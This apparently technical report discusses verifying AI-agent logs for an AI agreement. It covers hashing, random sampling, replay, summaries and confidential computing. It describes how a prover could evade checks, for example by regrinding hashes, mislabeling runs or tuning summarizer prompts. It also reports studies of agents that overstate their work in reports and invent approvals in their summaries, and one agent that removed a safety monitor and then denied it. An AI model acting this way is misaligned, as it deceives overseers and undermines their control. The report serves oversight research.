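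Many records in agent logs are short enough to guess from their hashes. A validation score with four unknown digits has only 10,000 possible values, and a job's exit status usually has two likely ones. A verifier who received a separate hash of each score could hash every possible value, find the matches, and reconstruct the lab's experimental results without requesting any records.

The usual remedy is a salt, a random string that the prover adds to each record before hashing and stores alongside it. A 16-byte salt makes guessing impossible in practice and would add about 6 KB to the example run. Salts also help in Merkle trees, because a proof for one record reveals the hash of its neighbor. In the four-record example, proving record 4 gives the verifier C, the hash of the validation score.

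### What the prover still has to store

Hashes shrink the verifier's archive but not the prover's. In the middle case, the prover still pays about $1.3 million a year for three copies of everything, while the verifier pays about $5,000 for one hash per step. A full archive of its own would cost the verifier another $1.3 million.

A hash without its preimage shows that some data existed at a certain time, but not what the data contained. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the content cannot be recovered if their store of full records is lost. Zhang's recorder accepts hashes of a command's input and output without checking that the underlying files exist. A prover could therefore fill the log with random strings, and every proof would succeed until someone asked to see a file.

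The preimage must also match the original to the last byte. Lossless compression is fine because it restores the original exactly. Rebuilding the wrapping around streamed tokens works only if the prover keeps every timestamp and identifier that the wrapping contained. Correcting a typo or changing a line ending would make an honest prover's record fail the hash check.

An agreement has to specify what happens when a preimage is missing. If the verifier accepts a broken drive as an excuse, the prover can hide a forbidden experiment by breaking a drive. But if every missing preimage counts as a violation, an honest prover with a single copy risks being found in violation, since about 1.5% of drives fail each year. The cost of hash commitments therefore includes spare copies, even of data that the lab itself would never need again.

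Hashes can make it safer to delete data that the agreement doesn't require. Crosby and Wallach label the records and combine the labels up the tree, so that each branch lists the labels beneath it. The prover can then delete a branch and prove that it contained no label on the protected list. In one test, they deleted everything except the records from one computer, which made up about 2% of the log. The remaining data, including the hashes needed for the proof, took up 2.3% of the log's original size.

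An operator could use this method to keep the transcripts of research agents for six years and delete customers' chats after a month. But the proof covers only the labels, so an operator could label a forbidden experiment as a customer's chat and delete it under the same rule. To catch this, the verifier has to compare some of the labels with the text before the month is over.

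## Keeping or checking only a sample

A few thousand random checks will probably catch a prover that falsifies one record in a thousand, however large the archive is. The same checks would almost certainly miss a single small forbidden run.

### Two practices with the same name

"Sampling" can mean that the prover keeps a random share of its records and deletes the rest, or that the prover commits to all its records and keeps them, while the verifier checks only a random share. The table compares both practices with full retention and full reading. It uses the middle case, a 1% sample and a small language model as the reader.

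| | Keep all, read all | Keep all, read 1% | Keep 1%, read 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover's storage per year | $1.3 million | $1.3 million | $17,000 |
| Reading per year | $650 million | $6.5 million | $6.5 million |
| Chance that a particular run is still available | 100% | 100% | 1% |

The $17,000 pays for the sample and for one day of complete records, which the prover needs until the parties have drawn the sample. Deleting the other 99% saves nearly $1.3 million a year, but reading the sample costs five times that amount.

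Suppose a whistleblower reports that a run a year ago tested a forbidden training method. If the prover kept every transcript, it can produce the one for that run, and the verifier can check it against its hash. If the prover kept only 1% of transcripts, there is a 99% chance that only the hash remains. Baker and colleagues also suggest that a verifier with ambiguous findings should temporarily sample the suspicious area more heavily, which is possible only if the records still exist.

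Privacy is a better reason than cost to delete most records. Prompts can contain medical data or classified intelligence, and some AI companies let customers opt out of storage altogether. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping usage data for perhaps only a few days if checks find no discrepancies. Large customers could also keep their own records and submit them on request.

A sample of agent logs should consist of whole runs. If each run has 200 steps, a 1% sample of individual steps would include at least one step from 87% of runs, but only about two steps from each. A reviewer would lack the earlier conversation needed to understand or replay those steps.

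### How many checks are enough

Suppose a share *p* of the records is false. A randomly chosen record is genuine with probability 1 − *p*. If the verifier picks *k* records independently, the chance that all of them are genuine is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, a verifier makes 3,200 checks when 0.1% of records are false. The chance of missing every false record is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%, so the verifier has a 96% chance of finding at least one. The formula does not include the total number of records, so the result is the same for a million records as for a trillion.

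The verifier needs about 3/*p* checks for a 95% chance of detection. The last column below shows what each share amounts to in the middle case, which has about 16 billion runs a year if each run has 200 steps.

| Share of false records | Checks needed | False runs in the middle case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 160 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 16 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.6 million |
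| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 16,000 |

A prover can hide a lot of work in a small share of a data center's capacity. One thousandth of the reference data center's capacity is 100 GPUs running all year. About half of the innovations in the analysis Scher cites needed fewer than eight H100s.

The unfavorable case is one forbidden run among a million. If the verifier checks *k* different runs, the chance of finding it is *k* divided by a million, so 3,200 checks give a 0.32% chance. The verifier would have to check 500,000 runs for even odds and 950,000 for a 95% chance.

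Sampling is more likely to find a forbidden project that has many runs. If the verifier checks a share *f* of all runs and the project has *m* runs, the chance of checking at least one of them is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ. With a 1% sample, a project of 100 runs has a 63% chance of discovery, and one of 300 runs has a 95% chance. Sampling at this rate would probably catch an agent that works on a forbidden idea every night for a year but miss one that needs only a single run.

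These figures assume that every check gives the right answer. If a reviewer recognizes a forbidden run only half the time, the verifier needs twice as many checks. A test that wrongly flags 1% of genuine records would produce 32 false alarms in 3,200 checks of an honest prover. Baker and colleagues would start with a request for clarification, then move to a focused investigation. They would ask the prover to switch off its chips only in extreme cases.

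### Who draws the sample, and when

The prover must commit to its records before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise it can prepare honest records for the chosen runs and falsify the others. Drawing the sample during the work has a similar weakness, because the prover can change how it runs the model once it knows which queries are in the sample.

The prover also should not draw the sample itself, even with a rule that looks random. Suppose the rule is to keep every record whose hash falls in the lowest 1% of possible values. A prover that wants to exclude a forbidden run can add a space to a prompt and recompute the hash. Because 99% of values fall outside the sample, one or two attempts are usually enough. Baker and colleagues describe this attack and note that an exact replay would catch changes that affect the model's output, but some changes to the input may leave the output the same.

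A verifier that draws the sample alone could pick the prover's most valuable projects and claim the choice was random. The two sides could instead draw the sample together, using the coin-flip protocol that Cankaya and colleagues propose for network headers, so that neither controls the choice. The side that reveals its secret number second can work out the result beforehand and back out if it dislikes it, so the agreement should treat a refusal to reveal as a failed check.

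Stratified sampling divides the records into groups and checks a larger share of some groups than of others. Suppose 1,000 of a million runs are unusually large and the verifier can make 3,200 checks. It could check all the large runs and use the remaining 2,200 checks on the rest. Any large forbidden run would then be checked, while an ordinary run's chance of being checked would fall from 0.32% to 0.22%.

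If an agreement restricts research, the lab's own research agents are an obvious group to check heavily. On the lower estimate, they produce 32 TB of new text a year, as much as 20 million runs of the example's size. A small model could read all of it for about $800,000, and the verifier could then sample customers' runs at a much lower rate.

The prover's best response is to make a forbidden run look ordinary, for instance by splitting it into small jobs or labeling it as a customer's work. If the verifier samples random GPU-hours instead of random runs, splitting loses much of its benefit, because ten small jobs are together as likely to be sampled as one large job with the same total GPU-hours. The verifier should also group the records using its own measurements as well as the prover's labels, and check some records from every group.

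### Taps that record a random sample

Sampling is unavoidable for the traffic between chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that a single network tap would fill a 1 TB drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds if it stored everything. The slower rate is 100 GB a second, which is typical of connections between servers. If each of the reference data center's 12,500 eight-GPU servers had one such tap, the taps could record up to 39 million PB a year. Keeping a millionth of that would still take 39 PB, which is more than the entire log in the middle case.

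In the protocol that Baker and colleagues sketch, the verifier installs tamper-evident taps on every AI chip, or on larger units such as servers, after both sides have inspected them. The taps log random samples of everything going in or out, including kernels, the small programs that GPUs run. On separate chips that both sides have secured, the verifier reruns some of the kernels to check that their instructions do what the prover declared. It then compares the kernels and the other data with the prover's account of the workload.

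Baker and colleagues call this last comparison an unsolved problem. Nobody has shown how to establish from traffic samples that a cluster ran only the declared program. Taps close to the chips would reveal the most, but installing them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced and proprietary hardware in the data center. Taps farther out are easier to install but capture less. Encryption is another obstacle, especially in confidential-computing mode, because the prover would have to share its keys with the devices that analyze the traffic. Even a good version of the comparison would probably leave a small share of computing unexplained.

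### Re-running parts of a training run

Scher and Thiergart propose sampling the computation itself. The verifier randomly picks two neighboring checkpoints from the operator's registry. A data center that both sides trust then loads the first checkpoint, repeats the training between the two, and compares the result with the second.

Suppose 10,000 GPUs train a model with 70 billion parameters for 90 days. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run costs $43 million. A checkpoint with optimizer state takes up about 1 TB, so hourly checkpoints add up to 2.2 PB and cost $108,000 a year to store in three copies. Repeating one hour of training to check it costs $20,000. A hundred checks would cost $2 million, or 5% of the original run, and would have a 95% chance of exposing a prover that had falsified 3% of the hours.

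More frequent checkpoints would save money here. Saving one every six minutes raises the storage cost to $1.1 million but cuts the cost of a hundred checks to $200,000. With the same hundred checks, the verifier tests less of the run, but the detection formula gives the same result if the share of false segments is the same.

Scher and Thiergart describe several problems with their own proposal. The verifier's facility needs the code and the model, which may be among a government's most sensitive secrets. They estimate that a data center both sides trust is one to six years away and say it might require new chips. An operator could also disguise one large run as many small ones, so Scher and Thiergart suggest starting each run from provably random weights.

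Another difficulty is that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory may use 1.5 × 10²⁵ in practice, and a dishonest operator could hide other work in the difference. More generally, Scher and Thiergart consider it unclear whether the method would work against a determined adversary.

Random checks are particularly weak against what Baker and colleagues call "glue-ing", in which the prover presents pieces of different runs as one continuous run, because only the joins are false. If the 2,160 hours in the example contain one join, a hundred checks have a 5% chance of finding it. A test that takes little compute and is run on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's weights, would work better.

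A prover could hide finished weights in the training data and declare training code that copies them out. The replay would match, so the verifier also has to inspect the code.

### What a replay needs

To make an agent run replayable, the prover has to store several things besides the transcript:

- the exact version of the model;
- the random seed and sampling settings, which determine how the model chooses among likely tokens;
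- the software version, the kernels and the type of chip;
- how the software divided the model among chips;
- which other requests the chips processed in the same batch.

Most of these are the same for millions of runs, so the log needs only one copy of each and references to it. The batch details change constantly, but a list of when each request joined and left a batch should take only tens of bytes per entry.

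A replay takes the tool outputs from the log, so a successful one shows that the model would have responded to them as recorded, but not that they were real. To check a validation score, for example, the verifier would have to repeat the training job that produced it.

Even an honest prover's run may not replay exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer can evaluate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. The order in which GPUs add long lists of numbers can depend on the batch size, so the same prompt can get a different answer when the server is busier. A tiny difference can change one token, and the model then generates every later token from different text.

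In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified batch size as the main reason a model can answer the same prompt differently even with random sampling switched off. Under that setting, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers. With kernels that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Baker and colleagues list other obstacles, all of which they consider fixable, including rare hardware errors and models that route a token to different internal components depending on what else is in the batch. The verifier also needs the same kind of chip as the prover. A verifier that doesn't trust those chips could emulate them in software, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this would take about 10,000 times as much computing.

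### Checking without identical results

A verifier can also allow for small differences. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the model's provider and the verifier use the same random seed. The verifier runs the recorded prompt and reply through its own copy of the model to find which token that copy would have chosen at each position. More than 98% of tokens match. Where they differ, the verifier measures how far its copy scored its own choice above the provider's, then averages this over many tokens. Rounding causes small gaps, while a different model or a wrong setting causes larger ones.

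The team tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. With 300 tokens of output, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a version with its weights compressed to four bits. Subtler changes usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The example run has about 104,000 tokens of output, easily enough to check the run as a whole, but a change confined to one 520-token step might go undetected.

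This approach does not slow the prover, and checking is cheaper than writing. A model can process existing text three to five times as fast as it can generate text, because it handles many tokens at once. At four times the reference speed, checking the 400,000 tokens of the example run takes 50 seconds and costs about 3 cents. The 3,200 checks from the earlier example would cost about $90. Even if a frontier model cost a hundred times as much to run, the checks would cost less than $10,000.

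Checking every run in the middle case would take about 26,000 GPUs running all year and cost $450 million. Checking a 1% sample would cost $4.5 million, more than three times as much as storing the whole archive.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested fingerprints, short sets of numbers that the provider computes from the model's internal values and saves during the run. Two tokens were enough to detect four-bit compression. Detecting a subtler change with near certainty took less than 0.4 bytes per token when both sides used the same type of chip, and up to 30 bytes when they used different types. At those rates, fingerprints for the middle case's output would take up between 0.7 and 57 PB a year.

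Fingerprints alone show only that a text and a set of internal values belong together, so a dishonest provider could compute valid fingerprints for text that the model never wrote. Comparing tokens under a shared seed makes this much harder.

The token method missed the smallest changes in one model when the "honest" group included different types of chip. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. The verifier also needs the model's weights, so for a secret model the comparison has to happen in a facility that the prover trusts.

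Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace replay, but they are far too slow. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a step of 520 tokens would take 16 days.

### What identical results cost

Exact replay would make checks simpler and remove the rounding differences that could be used to hide messages. But kernels with a fixed order of addition can't use some of the methods that make GPUs fast. *CoRun* (2026) found that fixing the order slowed every type of operation it measured. Most of the lost time was in matrix multiplication and attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another.

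The first kernels from Thinking Machines Lab lengthened a test from 26 to 42 seconds. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, reduced the extra time to about 34%. In *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed exact results slowed the ten others in its batch, and total throughput fell by 56%.

Other methods keep the fast kernels and instead control the conditions they run under. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of each batch. In tests with small batches, this added 5.4% to 6.9% to the running time, while batch-invariant kernels more than doubled it. *EigenAI* (2026) reports a delay of 1.8% with its own kernels on Hopper GPUs.

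The next table converts these results into lost throughput, assuming that throughput falls in proportion as tasks take longer. The last column applies the loss to the $1.75 billion a year that the reference data center's GPUs would earn.

| Method | Throughput lost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| First kernels from Thinking Machines Lab | 38% | $670 million |
| SGLang's version | 26% | $450 million |
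| Mixed batch in *LLM-42* | 56% | $980 million |
| Batch-invariant kernels in *BlockLock* | Over 50% | Over $880 million |
| Fixed batch shape in *BlockLock* | 5–6% | $90–110 million |
| *EigenAI* | 1.8% | $31 million |

The tests used different models, chips and loads, so the ranking is only rough. Load can matter a great deal. *Detent* (2026) measured delays per token of 1.6 to 6.3 times normal in SGLang's deterministic mode and 2.8 to 10.3 times normal in that of vLLM, a similar program. *Detent* traces much of the problem to software that switches kernels when the batch size changes. It keeps the choice of kernel constant, and its title describes the result as "near-stock speed".

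*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the most encouraging example, describes a large production model whose kernels give identical results throughout training and use. It reports "minimal performance overhead" but gives no percentage. DeepSeek wanted these kernels for its own reasons, such as finding bugs and keeping training consistent with later use. If other labs do the same, exact replay may add little to the cost of an agreement.

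A prover can avoid slowing down its chips by recording the batch details instead. Cankaya and colleagues note that many fast systems already give identical results when the hardware, kernels and batch size are the same. The verifier then has to repeat whole batches, including other users' requests. If a model occupies eight GPUs and the example run keeps them busy for 33 minutes, repeating everything they did costs about $9. At that price, 3,200 checks cost less than $30,000, far below the smallest loss in the table.

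### Storing a token or computing it again

Keeping a million tokens of text for a year, in three copies at $50 per terabyte, costs about 0.02 cents. Generating them again costs 28 cents at the reference speed, or 1,400 times as much. It therefore makes no sense to delete text to save space and regenerate it later, and no model can regenerate the tool outputs.

The reverse is true for the model's internal tensors, the large arrays of numbers it computes on the way to each token. If a model has 80 layers and each produces 8,192 two-byte numbers per token, the tensors take up 1.3 MB for every four-byte token. Keeping them for a million tokens would cost $66 a year, while recomputing them from the stored text would cost about 7 cents. For the middle case, a year of tensors would fill 8.5 million PB and cost about $430 billion to store.

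A prover should therefore keep the text and let the verifier recompute the tensors for the runs it checks. The verifier still needs something from the original run to compare them with. A hash works only if the replay matches the original bit for bit. Otherwise, the prover has to save fingerprints that tolerate rounding.

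## Keeping summaries instead of transcripts

Replacing transcripts with summaries saves no money if a language model has to write the summaries. It costs about 4 cents for a small model to read the example run of 200 steps, which would pay for keeping the run's full text on disk for 500 years. Summaries are still useful because people can read them in minutes and they can reveal less of what a lab is working on.

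### What goes in and what comes out

A lab can shorten a log in several ways. A program can extract fixed fields from the records, such as times, tools, job numbers and chip-hours. A separate model can read the transcript and write a summary of the run. Or the lab can keep the agent's own report on its work, which coding agents usually give in their last message. The table uses the example run, which has 1.6 MB of text, and assumes 200 bytes of fields per step, 500 tokens for the separate model's summary and 1,000 tokens for the agent's report.

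| | Extracted fields | Separate model's summary | Agent's own report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Tool calls, tool outputs, job metadata | The whole transcript | Whatever is still in the agent's context |
| What comes out | Times, tools, jobs, chip-hours | The aim, main actions and results | The agent's account of what it did |
| Size | 40 KB | 2 KB | 4 KB |
| Reduction | 40 times | 800 times | 400 times |
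| A question it may leave open | What idea did the experiment test? | What learning rate did the third job use? | Did the tests really pass? |

Extracted fields are the most reliable, because a program copies or counts them without interpreting anything. But somebody has to choose the fields in advance. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents had opened every file they were asked to review. Its program searched the tool outputs for lines of text that occur in only one file. A log that kept only file names and commands could not have answered the question.

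Keeping the agent's own report adds almost no overhead, since the agent writes it anyway. After compaction, though, the agent is working from a summary of its earlier steps, so its report may repeat any errors in that summary.

### The price of reading everything

The cost of having a separate model write the summary depends mainly on how much text it has to read. Suppose input costs 10 cents per million tokens for a small model and $5 for a large one, the price assumed earlier for fresh input to a frontier model. The model reads the example run's 400,000 tokens only once, which costs 4 cents with the small model and $2 with the large one. Writing a 500-token summary adds at most 1.5 cents. The run itself costs about $24.50 at the same frontier prices: $1.48 for new input, $3.12 for output and $19.90 for re-sent context.

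| Steps in the run | Original bill | Small reader's share | Large reader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $0.45 | 0.7% | 33% |
| 50 | $2.38 | 0.4% | 21% |
| 200 | $24.50 | 0.2% | 8% |

In longer runs, the reader's cost is a smaller share of the agent's, because re-sent context makes up more of the agent's bill and adds nothing to the reader's.

The example lab has 1,000 researchers and spends $2 million a day on agents, which produce or read 22 to 104 billion new tokens a day. Using a small model to read and summarize that text would add $2,200 to $10,400 a day, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the agent bill. A large model would add $110,000 to $520,000 a day, or 6% to 26%. Keeping one day's text on disk for a year costs $4 to $21.

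In the middle case, a large reader at $5 per million tokens would cost about $32 billion a year, 18 times what all the GPUs would earn. A model at that price would be much larger than the reference data center's speed implies. But even the small reader would cost $650 million a year, 500 times the cost of the disks.

The savings come from people's time. A person needs 20 hours to read the example run and about a minute and a half to read a 500-token summary. At $100 an hour, reading the summary costs $2.50 instead of $2,000, so even using the large reader saves money if somebody would otherwise have to read the run.

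A cheap model may write worse summaries, however. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce published AI research. At each compaction, either the agent's own model or a smaller one, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the summary the agent continued from. With the smaller model's summaries, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same with either summarizer. A lab therefore can't assume that a cheap summarizer tested on one model's transcripts will work on another's.

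### Two systems in use

One reviewer could read the summaries of 80,000 runs in a working year, or about 100 full transcripts. But even on the lower estimate, the example lab's agents produce as much text each year as 20 million such runs, so reading every summary would still take 250 reviewers.

Anthropic handles this problem by summarizing the summaries. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal et al., 2025) describes how the company watches for misuse of a feature that lets Claude models operate a computer. A model first condenses each interaction, up to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the languages used. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one model call, so the model can then report on everything one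 user did, rate how harmful it looks, and cite typical interactions for a person to open.

The second stage can reveal patterns that no single interaction shows. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers. A verifier would have a similar problem with a prover that splits a forbidden project into many ordinary-looking runs. The system can also catch things its instructions do not explicitly mention, as it did when it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

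Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the originals. Counting those with minor flaws, they judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether the use was harmful. That is good for spotting misuse, since a persistent abuser leaves many interactions, but less reassuring if the summary is the only record. In the middle case of 16 billion runs, the remaining 2% would be 320 million runs without a complete enough summary.

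OpenAI reduced transcripts much further in a study of how people use Codex. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used models to label each request by type of user and by task, without researchers reading the messages. A small model, gpt-5-mini, also estimated how long the work would take an experienced person. Each result fits into a few dozen bytes. To limit the work, the team labeled tasks for 4% of outside users and estimated times for 0.1% of individual accounts.

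A model assigns these labels and can get them wrong, even though they look like extracted fields. The team checked the user types against the job titles of a small group of employees and found that more than 90% of engineers were labeled as developers. That is accurate enough to follow a trend, such as the share of users who delegated at least one task that would take a person eight hours, which rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026.

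The summary would not be enough to find a single forbidden experiment, because the task list has a label for managing scheduled jobs and batch runs but none for training AI models. A verifier who wanted to separate training runs from other jobs would have to relabel the original messages using a new list.

### What summaries leave out

Even an honest summarizer can't know which details will matter later. *KVMem* (2026) gives a short argument for why this is unavoidable. Write *C*(*H*) for the summary of a history *H*. Because summarizing discards information, there can be two different histories with the same summary:

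*C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂), although *H*₁ ≠ *H*₂

If two different runs fit the same summary, nobody can use it to answer a later question whose answer differs between them. For example, "the agent tuned the training settings and improved the score" describes both a run that used only permitted methods and one that briefly tried a forbidden method and dropped it.

According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), compression first discards exact numbers, edge cases, exceptions and fine distinctions. In AI research, these details include the settings and scores that a verifier would need to repeat an experiment. Models may also misjudge what is important. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that recent models struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks.

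In the measurements so far, summaries omit information far more often than they invent it. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) tested methods for condensing conversations into an agent's long-term memory, using a language model to judge the results. The best method omitted something in 8.08% of updates, distorted something in 0.14% and invented something in 0.01%.

Salle and colleagues listed 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection, then checked whether the next summary still contained them. The summaries omitted 19% of the instructions, or 24.5% according to a second judge. They omitted 6.2% of instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

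The losses add up when an agent writes each summary from the one before. In a benchmark with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, even though the prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. The losses also varied widely by model, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73.

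Salle and colleagues suspect that models keep what they need to continue the task, which rarely includes rules against something. A summarizer working for a verifier would have different instructions and might do better. But these agents also had an instruction to preserve constraints, so a lab would have to test whether different instructions help.

### Errors that favor the writer

Agents' own reports are much less reliable than Anthropic's summaries. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with the records of the work. In 37.24% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported.

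The claims often accompany real work. In one case, the agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong place, so the user didn't get the change they wanted. In another, the agent reported that a fix was running and healthy, but the healthy version was the old one, without the fix.

In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user objected, 69.3% overstated success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which asked coding agents to build other agents, found errors in the same direction in a small sample. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which described the work as complete. None of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion turned out to be wrong.

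Smyth and colleagues tested this under controlled conditions. They gave twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, sets of documents or code to review, all small enough to fit in the models' context. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its report or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

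In October 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent assigned to migrate a program had removed the program's connection to a safety monitor, then falsely told the user that it had not (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Someone who kept only the agent's report would have a false record that the monitor was still connected, while a log of file changes would show the removal.

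Summaries that agents write for themselves can also contain permissions nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested two small open models on artificial office and coding tasks with a known list of permissions. Between 0.1% and 1.3% of the models' compaction summaries described an action as approved when it wasn't, and 1.2% to 2.4% contained a restriction that didn't exist. The true rates may be higher, because AI reviewers confirmed errors only in summaries that a simple program had flagged.

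In one of these tasks, a named person approved a change and then withdrew the approval. The summary still listed the approval, and the agent made the change in two of four repeats. In 120 runs with such summaries, replacing the false approvals with neutral text cut unauthorized actions from 24 to 7. The drop was smaller in a later set of 48 runs, from 17 to 11.

Chu also cites OpenAI figures on summaries that two of its models wrote during reinforcement learning. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of the other's for containing instructions to hide failures or invent missing data.

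A separate model is less likely to describe the agent's work too favorably, but in an AI agreement the prover may choose that model and write its prompt. Small changes to a prompt can affect the summaries. When Chu replaced the sentence "Some actions need approval" in the agents' standing instructions with a more precise one, the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3%. A prover could make similarly small changes so that its summaries are vaguer about forbidden work.

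### How much a summary reveals

A 500-token summary of a 400,000-token transcript exposes far less, because it leaves out the code, most of the data and most personal details. Anthropic still gives summaries the same access controls as the original conversations. This is a sensible precaution for AI research, because a valuable idea can fit into one sentence, and a good summary would include it.

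A prover could therefore give the verifier answers to fixed questions instead of prose. For example, a model could answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear" when asked whether a run tested any method on the restricted list, and the prover could withhold the explanation. These answers reveal about as little as the labels in OpenAI's study, but a person can learn less from them than from prose.

The prover and the verifier would have to agree on the summarizer. Sumers and colleagues withhold their exact prompt to make attacks on the summarizer harder. A prover would probably insist on inspecting the prompt to make sure it doesn't extract trade secrets. The prover could then test wordings in private until it found one that made a forbidden run look harmless. The verifier's best protection is being able to check summaries against the transcripts.

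### Tying a summary to its original

The parties can combine a short summary with a full transcript that stays in the prover's archive:

- When a run ends, the prover builds a Merkle tree over its records and sends the root to the verifier.
- The agreed model reads the transcript and writes a summary that cites the records behind each claim.
- The prover sends the summary, or the answers to the fixed questions, together with the version of the model and a hash of its prompt.
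- The verifier selects some runs because they look suspicious and others at random, and the prover opens the cited records or the whole transcript.

For the example run, a verifier could check a claim about a validation score by seeing only the record of that score and a 288-byte proof. Similarly, when a report suggests misuse, Anthropic's reviewers open the interactions it cites and a random sample of the user's other interactions. A verifier would need a random sample too, because whoever writes the summary also chooses which records to cite.

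The hash doesn't show that the summary is accurate, so somebody has to compare it with the transcript. If one summary in a thousand is misleading, checking 3,000 without error gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reading every transcript in full would take people 60,000 hours and cost $6 million. A large model could read them for about $6,000.

Models can detect unfaithful claims in a report fairly well when they have the full transcript. Yang and colleagues built a detector with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that reads the report alongside the transcript. It caught 86.98% of unfaithful claims, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught only 59.71% when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims.

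False alarms would be a bigger problem where misleading summaries are rare. The detector wrongly flagged 2.24% of faithful claims. If it performed equally well on summaries by a separate model, the verifier would need about 3,450 comparisons to make up for the claims it misses. With almost six claims per summary, those comparisons would produce about 450 false alarms and three real ones. If a person could resolve each alarm in ten minutes by reading the cited records, the work would take 75 hours and cost about $7,500.

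The prover still has to keep the whole archive. In the middle case, summaries of every run would add 32 TB to it, which would cost $1,600 a year to store. The parties could agree to delete the transcripts after six years and keep the summaries longer. The verifier would then have nothing to check the summaries against, so any mistake in them would be permanent.

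## How much confidential computing slows AI models in use

With tuned software, a language model in confidential-computing mode (CC mode) loses between 1% and 8% of its throughput in most tests, and up to 15% when its replies are short. With ordinary software it often loses 10% to 40%. The chips calculate about as fast in CC mode as outside it, and nearly all the slowdown comes from moving data and commands to and from them.

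### What a verifier gains

CC mode makes it much harder for a prover to feed the recorder false records, which hashing can't prevent. The prover and verifier first agree on a software package containing the model server, the harness and the recorder. The prover loads it into a confidential virtual machine, an isolated part of a server whose memory the CPU encrypts, so even the server's owner can't read or change it. The CPU and GPU then attest to the software they have loaded. If it matches the agreed package, the verifier releases a key that the recorder uses to sign its entries. A validly signed entry must have come from the approved software, unless somebody has broken the hardware's protections.

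Companies already use this approach to reassure customers. The AI company Cohere plans to publish the software behind its confidential service so that outside auditors can check that it doesn't log, export or leak customers' data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*). A verifier would instead want to check that the software logs everything it should.

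Attestation itself adds almost no delay. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026) describes it as typically a one-time step at startup that doesn't slow individual requests.

The protection has limits that matter when the prover is a state. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that Nvidia's design doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the wiring. Attestation for groups of GPUs also has a gap. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that on Nvidia's B300 servers, a customer can't verify the software that controls the switches between the GPUs.

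### Following the data

When a request reaches the server, the text first sits in the virtual machine's encrypted memory. A GPU would normally fetch it from there directly, but in CC mode it can't. Instead, the CPU encrypts the data with a key it shares with the GPU and puts it in a bounce buffer, a staging area that both can reach. The GPU then fetches the data and decrypts it. The model's output takes the same route back.

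The CPU also sends the GPU a stream of commands, most of them to run a particular kernel. In CC mode, these commands travel over an encrypted control channel.

Large models need a third path, between GPUs, because they are split across several GPUs that exchange partial results many times per token. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, encrypt the links between GPUs. The older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, leave those links unencrypted and isolate the GPUs as a group.

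Once data reach the GPU, they are stored and processed unencrypted, because a hardware firewall blocks outside access to the GPU's memory. The table shows what happens on each path, using B300 measurements by Yin and Wang and B200 measurements from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* by Asad and Grunseid (2026).

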